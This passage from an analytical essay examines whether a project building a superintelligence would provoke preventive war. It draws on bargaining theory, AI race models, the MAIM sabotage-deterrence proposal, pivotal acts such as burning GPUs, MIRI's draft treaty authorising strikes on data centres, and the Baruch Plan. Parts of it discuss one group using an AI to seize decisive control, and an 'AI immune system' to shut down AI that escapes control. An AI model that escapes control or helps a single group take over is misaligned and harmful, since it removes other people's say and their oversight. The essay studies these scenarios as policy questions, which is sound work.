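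Suppose Russia is 90 per cent confident of winning and Japan is 50 per cent confident, and that war would again destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Russia would accept no less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the total, and Japan no less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These shares add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole, so no deal could satisfy both.

An AI project's strength is even harder to judge than an army's. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. The builders also have reasons to mislead people, since they may want investors to think they are close to success and foreign intelligence services to think they are far from it.

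Some prizes also seem impossible to share, such as a throne or control of the only superintelligence. Fearon finds this a less convincing cause of war, because states can usually take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a war over an indivisible prize is already a destructive lottery, so both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. Two evenly matched states could toss a coin for the superintelligence, but nobody could make the loser stand by while the winner built it.

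Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as a case of the remaining cause, that states often can't bind themselves to keep a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the years before advanced AI. It gives this cause more weight than private information and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

### The peace they would have to accept

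A state that is growing stronger may offer its neighbour generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones later. The neighbour can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon writes that the neighbour fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, and he stresses that it doesn't have to expect an attack.

Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear started the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk war.

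A benign wish puts rivals in a similar position. Eastland, the state whose project came second, may dislike the peace it would have to live under even if it is sure that the winner's AI will never hurt anybody.

Powell works out how large a shift in power must be to lead to war. Suppose a rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today, a war destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner keeps the rest for good. A declining state that fights now can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of everything from then on. If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least what it could get by fighting later.

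| Rising state's later chance of winning | What it can insist on | Most the declining state can keep | What the declining state expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Fighting becomes the better choice once the later chance exceeds 55 per cent, a rise of 25 percentage points. In general, if Δ is the rise in the chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys, the declining state prefers to fight when

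Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

This version of the condition assumes that both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present. If they are less patient, the rising state can sometimes prevent war by making large concessions while it is still weak. It has decades to make them if it rises slowly, but hardly any time if it rises suddenly. Goldstein also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift gives the declining state less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an agreement.

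A hard takeoff would be about as large and sudden as a shift in power can be, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Even the 0.20 in that row is probably too high. The declining state keeps that much only because the rising state would rather give it up than destroy the same amount by fighting, and a superintelligence might take everything without destroying much.

The same condition gives a reason for restraint. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, one side's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points to make fighting worthwhile, which is impossible. A full war between nuclear powers could easily destroy that much. But a rival might be able to stop an AI project without a full war. If stopping it destroyed only 2 per cent of what was at stake, a rise of just over two percentage points would make an attack worthwhile. Powell's formula describes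 a fight for everything, so it is only a rough guide to sabotage, but it suggests that an attack is more likely when there are less destructive ways to stop a project.

A small demand can provoke a war too, if granting it would make the other side much stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The Winter War followed. People who build a machine that only prevents other superintelligences are making a similarly small demand, but a rival who agrees to it could never again refuse them anything.

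A machine might be able to make a kind of commitment that Russia, Stalin and other governments can't. Fearon's rising state breaks its word because its new strength gives it a reason to, even if its motives never change. A machine whose fixed goal included keeping the promise would have no such reason, however strong it became. But before the launch, the rival is dealing with people who can still change the goal, and it would need a way to check what they had built.

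### What a promise is worth

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on whether the rival believes the builders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rival values the world as it is at 0.5. If it attacks, it has a 0.6 chance of stopping the project and keeping that world. If the attack fails, it gets nothing. Attacking costs it 0.1 either way, so an attack is worth

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2.

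The builders promise the rival an outcome worth 0.4 under their wish, somewhat less than what it has now. A government might face this if it would keep its wealth but lose some of its influence. If the rival thinks the promise is true with probability *b*, and expects nothing if it is false, holding back is worth 0.4 × *b*. It will hold back only if *b* is at least 0.5.

If the rival's losses from attacking were 0.3 instead, an attack would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. The rival would have nothing to gain by attacking even if it were certain the builders were lying. The table shows how much the rival must trust the builders before it holds back.

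| What the builders promise | Trust needed if attacking costs 0.1 | If it costs 0.2 | If it costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% | None |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% | None |
| 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% | None |
| 1.0 | 20% | 10% | None |

A kinder wish helps, because doubling the value of what the rival is promised halves the trust it needs. But no promise can be worth more than 1 on this scale. If an attack costs 0.1 and the rival's trust is below 20 per cent, it will attack even if the builders promise it everything it could want. The builders would have to raise that trust with evidence before a kinder wish could make any difference.

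These figures assume that a rival whose attack fails gets nothing. But a benign machine might not take revenge, and CEV would count the attackers' wishes too. Suppose the rival expects to get the promised 0.4 even after a failed attack, provided that the promise is true. Attacking is then worth 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × *b*, or 0.2 + 0.16*b*, and the rival holds back only if its trust is at least 83 per cent. Because forgiveness makes attacking safer, a forgiving project needs more trust than one that threatens to punish attackers. A builder could threaten punishment, but that would make the wish less benign.

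The chance of stopping the project falls as the project advances. Suppose the rival's trust is 30 per cent, so that holding back is worth 0.12. It should attack today, when an attack is worth 0.2. If its chance of success falls to 0.3 by next year, an attack will be worth only 0.05 and it should hold back, even though the builders will have done nothing to reassure it. A rival who foresees this decline will attack now rather than wait for better evidence.

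### When there is far more to share

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, is more hopeful. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that very large growth changes what is worth fighting over. If advanced AI multiplies the world's resources by a thousand, anyone with a reasonable share will be enormously rich, and a larger share will add little.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Suppose two states each have half of today's resources, and count the total as 1.

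| One state's position | Its resources | Gain in logarithmic utility over today |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's total | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine-tenths of today's total | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| A twentieth of a thousandfold total | 50 | 4.61 |
| Half of a thousandfold total | 500 | 6.91 |
| Nine-tenths of a thousandfold total | 900 | 7.50 |

A state that expects half of the larger total could instead fight for nine-tenths of it. If losing would leave it where it is today, fighting would be worthwhile only with a better than 92 per cent chance of winning, because the gain from half (6.91) is 92 per cent of the gain from nine-tenths (7.50). Without growth, the state would gain nothing from peace, so it might fight for nine-tenths with a much lower chance of winning.

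But growth doesn't make the larger share less attractive in itself, since moving from half to nine-tenths adds 0.59 in both worlds. The rival holds back because it could lose the growth by fighting. If it could stop the project and build a similar machine of its own a year later, it would get the growth anyway, and the extra 0.59 would be as attractive as before.

Logarithmic utility also gives more weight to the risk of a false promise. Suppose the builders offer a rival half of the thousandfold total, which would make it a thousand times richer. If they are lying, it will end up with a thousandth of what it has today. The possible gain and the possible loss in utility are both 6.91, so a rival that sees less than a 50 per cent chance of the builders keeping their promise would expect to end up worse off than it is now.

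Drexler's argument is weak for governments like Northland's, which care mainly about rank, because a government with half of everything would still have only half after everything had grown a thousandfold. It also doesn't work well for governments that want to spread a doctrine. A government that thinks everyone on Earth should follow its religion could spend its new wealth on missionaries, but other countries would also have a thousand times more to spend on theirs. Abundance should most reassure people who want to live well and don't mind much who else does, but they were probably already the least likely to attack.

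### Keeping the project secret

Builders who doubt that anyone will believe them could try to hide. Yudkowsky had allowed for a takeoff lasting two years. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible a year in, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping something secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of.

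One reader later pointed out that Apple usually keeps its products secret by telling employees only what they need to know, and that hedge funds protect their source code. Another replied that Google leaked a lot, though apparently not its code, perhaps because anyone who leaked that would probably get caught.

Readers also worried that the leak might come from a believer in CEV. One asked what the project would do with an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed CEV's programming. Another reader thought that a programmer who cared enough about CEV to keep the secret would also care enough to kill anyone about to get it wrong. A third agreed in principle but doubted that such people would make good teammates.

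A government that feared losing its power for good would try much harder to find out about a rival's AI project than Apple's competitors try to find out about its next phone. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from the public and from most of the well over 100,000 people it employed, but the Soviet Union learned its secrets from spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A small project in a basement might be easier to hide, but today's leading AI systems need data centres large enough to see from space, so rivals would at least know where to look.

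Secrecy also prevents builders from reassuring people. In the illustration, a rival needs 50 per cent trust before it accepts a promise of 0.4. Suppose an open project could earn 60 per cent trust by showing outsiders its goals, tests and staff. The rival would not attack. If the same project hid and the rival found it, trust might be only 20 per cent, and the rival would attack. The builders could have avoided that risk by being open.

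If openness could raise trust only to 40 per cent, the rival would attack the open project anyway, and hiding would be the better gamble. Secrecy is therefore most attractive to builders who expect people not to believe them. Rivals can work this out too, so discovering a hidden project gives them another reason to distrust it. Once they know hidden projects are possible, they may also suspect a laboratory that is hiding nothing.

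Openness can also help a rival. Japan couldn't prove its strength in 1904 without giving away its plans. Similarly, an AI project might have to show its code to prove what its goals are, and a rival could use that code to catch up.

### How much rivals mind losing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams building a powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

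In the model, a team's *enmity* measures how much it minds another team winning. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its enmity is *e*, it values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with the same enmity, and each knows the other's ability. The leader's advantage in ability is 0.2.

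1. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can win only by taking slightly less care than *s* − 0.2.
2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI is safe.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. The follower therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than 0.2 ÷ *e*, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than that.

With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be as careful as possible and still win. At 0.4, its level of care can be at most 0.5 if it is to win, and half of such races end in disaster. At 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, even though neither team wants one.

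The teams in this model can't attack each other, but enmity would also affect a decision to attack. A team that doesn't care who wins gains nothing by stopping the leader. A benign wish should lower enmity if the other teams believe in it, and it might also let the leader be more careful.

Surprisingly, teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. This doesn't contradict the case for openness, because the teams learn how strong their competitors are but nothing new about their goals. Builders could try to reveal their goals without revealing exactly how far ahead they are, though a rival that feared a takeover would want to know both.

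In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed ways to reduce enmity between rivals. Hanson suggested that firms which own large shares in each other, or simply share values, may mind less if another firm wins. Yudkowsky added that competitors are more likely to share information if they have similar values and don't see themselves as racing for the Holy Grail. He thought this made Engelbart more likely to share the computer mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate.

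*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who want their own country to race to AGI. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the race for unclaimed stars. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because it leaves out the catastrophes that racing makes more likely, such as preventive war. They think preventive war is especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but the numbers are still useful for illustrating how the threat of an attack could change the decision. If a country that raced alone had more than a one in four chance of losing everything to an attack, racing would be worth less than 3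 to it, so it would do better to hold back as long as the other country did.

They also doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the rest. If rivals shared that doubt, they would have less reason to attack.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for using such threats comes from the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if any state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They might use anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of an AI to physical attacks on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the situation between the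 leading AI powers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives two reasons why rivals would act. A state that rushes to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the state kept control, it would threaten its rivals' survival. Neither reason depends on the wish, so a government that reasoned this way would sabotage a project to cure ageing as readily as a project to conquer the world.

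MAIM is supposed to keep the peace, since a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them. This transparency could also help a benign project by giving its rivals evidence about what it was doing.

The easier such a project is to sabotage, though, the more convincing its builders have to be to keep a rival from attacking. If the rival in the illustration gave up only 0.02 to attack, instead of 0.1, an attack would be worth 0.28, and the rival would need 70 per cent trust in the builders to hold back.

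The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate after it is attacked, but a country that threatens to sabotage a superintelligence has to act before the machine works. It must therefore rely on early signs, which are harder to read, and may strike a project that was years from success or had no plan to dominate anyone.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that states have a poor view of their rivals' progress and can't be confident that sabotage would stop them. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, also questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. If projects protected themselves well against cyberattacks, the main remaining threat would be missiles, and a nuclear power might not believe that anyone would bomb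 its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open to the idea, and think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing. Two other RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, warned in 2025 that the pursuit of human-level AI could cause instability even if nobody achieved it. States would act on their beliefs about their rivals' abilities and intentions, and a misreading could lead them to strike first. This resembles Hanson's 2008 warning about careless talk of total war.

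An attack can also succeed without solving the attacker's problem. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Iraq then began a larger and more secret weapons programme, which was still running when the Gulf War broke out ten years later. A rival that destroyed a data centre might likewise gain a few years and then face a better hidden project. In the illustration, the value of 0.5 for a successful attack would then be too high, and the rival would have less reason to attack.

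The historical evidence for premise 5 is mixed. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, as Fearon reports, argues that this motive is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower considered whether it might cost more to deter the Soviet Union forever than to fight it before it had a large nuclear force. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it attacked neither China nor the Soviet Union.

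A hard takeoff should be a stronger reason to attack than a rival's atomic bomb was, because the bomb let the Soviet Union and China defend themselves but didn't let them rule the United States. However, the government deciding whether to attack would have to believe that a hard takeoff was coming. American leaders had no doubt that atomic bombs worked, because their own country had already used two.

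## Settling the wish by agreement beforehand

Builders who don't want to take power over people without their consent could try to settle the wish with everyone else first. They would need to get governments that distrust one another to agree, and to decide what to do about any that refused.

Since 2008 Yudkowsky and his institute have moved from planning to build a Friendly AI towards seeking a treaty. But the treaty they now want would ban building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

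### Pivotal acts

Some writers define "pivotal act" more strictly than as an action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Under that definition, delaying AI by six years would qualify only if somebody also had a plan for using those years.

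Yudkowsky gave pivotal acts a central place in "AGI Ruin", his essay of June 2022 on why he expects AI to kill everyone. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Within about two years of one group being able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to do so too.
2. A careful group that builds only a weak, harmless AI therefore protects nobody, because a careless group will soon build a stronger one.
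3. So the careful group has to use its AI to stop the others while it still has a lead.
4. No weak AI could do this. If an act that modest were enough, people could carry it out today without any AI.

His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He didn't advocate doing this, and thought it slightly more drastic than necessary. He chose it because he thought the real candidates were all too politically unacceptable to mention, and he wanted an example he could honestly say he didn't support.

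Two months earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. He was writing about groups that intend to shut down all other projects by force, in which he included hacking their computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening to do any of these.

Critch expected a group like this to have trouble long before it had a powerful AI. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those people would find it hard to cooperate with anyone outside the group. As the group grew, its members would also begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

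Other companies would learn of the plan from employees who changed jobs. Those companies would fear for their property, and even for their own safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch thought this fear would make them race harder and take more risks. The plan would then make it more likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI, the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

Critch's predictions rest on his judgement of how people behave, but at least one real case fits them. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of rival company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most mental work.) DeepMind had announced no such plan. So fear of a takeover helped motivate a competitor, but giving up the intention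 to take over might not be enough to prevent that fear.

Critch didn't object to stopping dangerous AI by force. He thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he thought AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them. A company with a surprisingly capable AI could show it to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate it.

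In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions bring about the change together. Several states and companies might each design, build or install part of an "AI immune system", with more secure computers and a network of pulse devices to shut down any AI that escaped control. Because they would do this piece by piece, nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory was about to change the whole world.

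Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

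Critch's answer is good on who should decide, but it still requires force. A country that refuses to join a network of forty states still faces a power that wants to switch off its computers. But it has less reason to fear being ruled by one company, and more opportunity to object while the network is being built.

One reader of Critch's first essay replied instead on political grounds, writing that people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they don't expect anyone to persuade the United Nations to act, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This was reasonable in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, when few governments took the danger seriously. But it was also a prediction about governments, and Yudkowsky was soon asking them to act.

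### From building it to banning it

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AIs. Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), arguing that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and gradually lower the limit on training. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to reduce the risk from large training runs.

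Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the United States or China would start a war by bombing a data centre in the other's territory. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers discussed extracts from the article, one commenter argued that bombing a country that never signed a treaty is not treaty enforcement. Another thought that countries outside the Biological Weapons Convention would also risk an attack if they openly built such weapons, and that smaller countries would probably give in before anyone used force. A third mentioned Israel's air raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, which hadn't led to war. But a reader called Jason pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

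Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's plan made sense if the chance of AI killing everyone was above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20. Whether the plan makes sense also depends on how much of the danger a strike would remove. Suppose a strike has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, so that on average it kills a tenth. If it removed the whole danger from AI, it would save more lives than it took whenever that danger was above 10 per cent. If it removed only half, because other projects carried on, the threshold would be 20 per cent. If it removed a tenth, it would save only as many lives as it took, even if extinction were otherwise certain. Yudkowsky's case for force therefore needs an agreement that covers nearly everyone, since otherwise a strike would remove too little of the danger.

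In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares again argue that governments should be ready to destroy a data centre in a country that ignores their warnings, even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation. The book's website has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its Article XII would let members act against non-members as well as against one another. A note in the draft compares the danger of a single superintelligence built by a non-member to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

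The fullest version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the institute's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The team estimates that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

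The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²² floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, needs approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ is illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, powerful AI chips from 2022, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

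The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is low enough to escape monitoring.

The draft restricts the use of force more than the TIME article does, but it covers more cases. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence, or is about to, any member may take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The target can be a member, a country that never signed, a country that has left, or a private group. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.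 It must do only what is necessary and proportionate, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or annex territory.

An Executive Council reviews each attack, but normally only afterwards. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If either country bombed a third on weak evidence, the Council probably couldn't condemn the attack without the attacker's agreement.

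MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that signatories don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, and only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. Brazil, for example, would not have to bomb anyone, but it would have promised not to obstruct such measures.

### Whether this concedes Hanson's point

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it unfair to describe a Friendly AI project as declaring total war on the rest of humanity. Under the draft from his own institute, any member state would have grounds to bomb such a project. Saying that its AI was benign would not protect the team, because the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that *could* plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would. The draft also treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build one. It bases the right to attack on self-defence under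 Article 51 of the UN Charter, so it treats building a superintelligence unilaterally much as the law treats an armed attack.

This largely agrees with Hanson's prediction of how people would see such a project, and it supports premise 5, because people who foresaw a superintelligence have drafted rules for attacking first. It gives less support to the moral claim in premise 4, because Scher and colleagues mainly fear a machine that nobody can control, whereas the people Hanson had in mind would resent one that did what its builders intended. A farmer may stop his neighbour from letting off fireworks in a dry forest without thinking the neighbour wants to rule him. If the neighbour could prove the fireworks were harmless, the farmer would have no reason to stop him.

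Scher and colleagues also warn that if a company built a superintelligence that worked, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest that even after a proof of safety, governments may want to keep the ban until they have dealt with this concentration of power. This worry is close to Hanson's, and it applies even if the builder is benign.

### Whether the ban is itself a global wish

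Strictly speaking, the ban isn't a global wish, because human governments, rather than a superintelligence, would enforce it, but it would still settle something for everyone. The United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. A country that refused to sign would get no AI chips. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence.

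Members promise not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far this allows a state to strike first. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a clear violation of the Charter.

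The ban is easier to justify than a forced cure for ageing. A country that builds an uncontrollable AI endangers other countries, so Mill's principle would allow them to stop it. But this defence works only if the danger is real. A government that thinks the danger is slight will see two great powers denying it a valuable technology. Sick people also have a complaint if a superintelligence would have cured them, and Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might last for decades.

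People could also resist the ban, unlike a machine that does nothing except prevent other superintelligences. A determined country might build a superintelligence despite sanctions, as North Korea did with its nuclear weapons. Premise 3, that the objectors face a power they cannot resist, therefore holds for a small country but probably not for a large country with nuclear weapons. Because countries could resist, nobody can be sure the ban would work.

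It would also be easier to undo, since later governments could lift it. But the agreement has no end date, and the Council needs consensus to change it, so either the United States or China could keep it in force after everyone else wanted it to end.

### Sharing the machine

Other proposals would let somebody build a superintelligence but give everyone a share in it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested a *common good principle*, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought that developers could adopt it early, while none of them knew who would win the race, and that it might later become law. A company could still make money under the principle. It could promise, for example, to keep its profits up to a trillion dollars a year and divide the rest equally among everyone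 alive. If it made ten trillion in a year, each of eight billion people would receive about $1,100.

A company gives up almost nothing when it makes a promise like this, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do later. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, when the company was worth far more, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter, so the public purpose didn't disappear.

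In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom relies more on existing law. Private companies would develop AGI within rules set by governments, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Hanson suggested in 2008 that firms mind losing to each other less when they own parts of each other, and Bostrom's proposal would extend that idea to countries. For example, a government that owned a tenth of the leading company would lose money by sabotaging it.

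The proposal doesn't require governments to create a new world body, but it favours people who already have money. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, so if people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would own about 2 per cent of the company. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government, which could nationalise the company or change the law once the company's AI was powerful enough. The proposal relies on people investing across borders, but since January 2025 the United States has banned or restricted many American investments in Chinese AI.

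In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain clear military superiority, and would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. He hoped that as more countries joined, even the coalition's strongest opponents would find it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing.

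The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knows how to control such an AI, so the coalition would be racing to build something that could destroy its own members. Scher and colleagues count Amodei's essay among plans to race ahead while slowing opponents down, and reject such plans for much the same reason.

The plan would have difficulties even if the AI were perfectly controllable. China would have to watch the coalition become unbeatable and trust it to share afterwards, which is an almost pure case of the commitment problem. If China doubted the offer, it would have reason to act before the coalition's lead became decisive. Amodei could answer that voters, courts and a free press make democracies more likely to keep their word. That is a fair point about how democracies treat their own citizens, but Chinese citizens couldn't vote out an American government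 that broke its promise to China.

| Proposal | Who consents | Who is left out | What makes the promise credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good principle | Developers that adopt it | Everyone else has no say, though they are due a share | Very little, until it becomes law |
| Open global investment | The host government, the companies and anyone who buys shares | People with nothing to invest | Company and investment law, unless the host government overrides it |
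| Coalition of democracies | Member governments and their voters | Rivals, until they accept the coalition's terms | The members' own courts and elections |
| Ban on superintelligence | Governments that sign | Governments that refuse, and most members when the rules change | Inspections, monitored chips and the threat of force |

Inspectors can verify the ban better than the other agreements, because they can count chips but can't check what a government will intend in the future. Members of the ban also have less to promise each other, since none of them would have a superintelligence to share.

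### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a decisive technology under common control while only one of them had it. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country for secret work. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew about making them.

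Baruch also wanted violators to be punished swiftly, with no state able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. An earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, had not addressed penalties or the veto, in the hope that an authority that owned the mines and plants would notice a violation early enough for other countries to protect themselves.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order.

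| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Every country accepts inspection, and an authority takes over dangerous activities | Every country bans atomic weapons |
| Middle | Penalties without a veto come into force | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| End | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries work out how to check on one another |

Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have shown inspectors its uranium mines and industry while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have known which sites to bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The Soviet Union was in fact building one, and its first reactor started up on 25 December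 1946, a few days before the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, because most members of the United Nations sided with the United States and would probably have dominated the new authority. It had other reasons to doubt American intentions. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and in August Congress passed a law that kept atomic secrets even from Britain. Stalin might have refused any plan, because he wanted a bomb of his own, so putting the steps of Baruch's plan in a better order might not have saved it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

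Baruch's offer was generous in some ways, but the United States would have kept its advantage until everyone else had complied, as Amodei's coalition would. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control even at the risk of war, which would have made the offer to share atomic energy close to an ultimatum.

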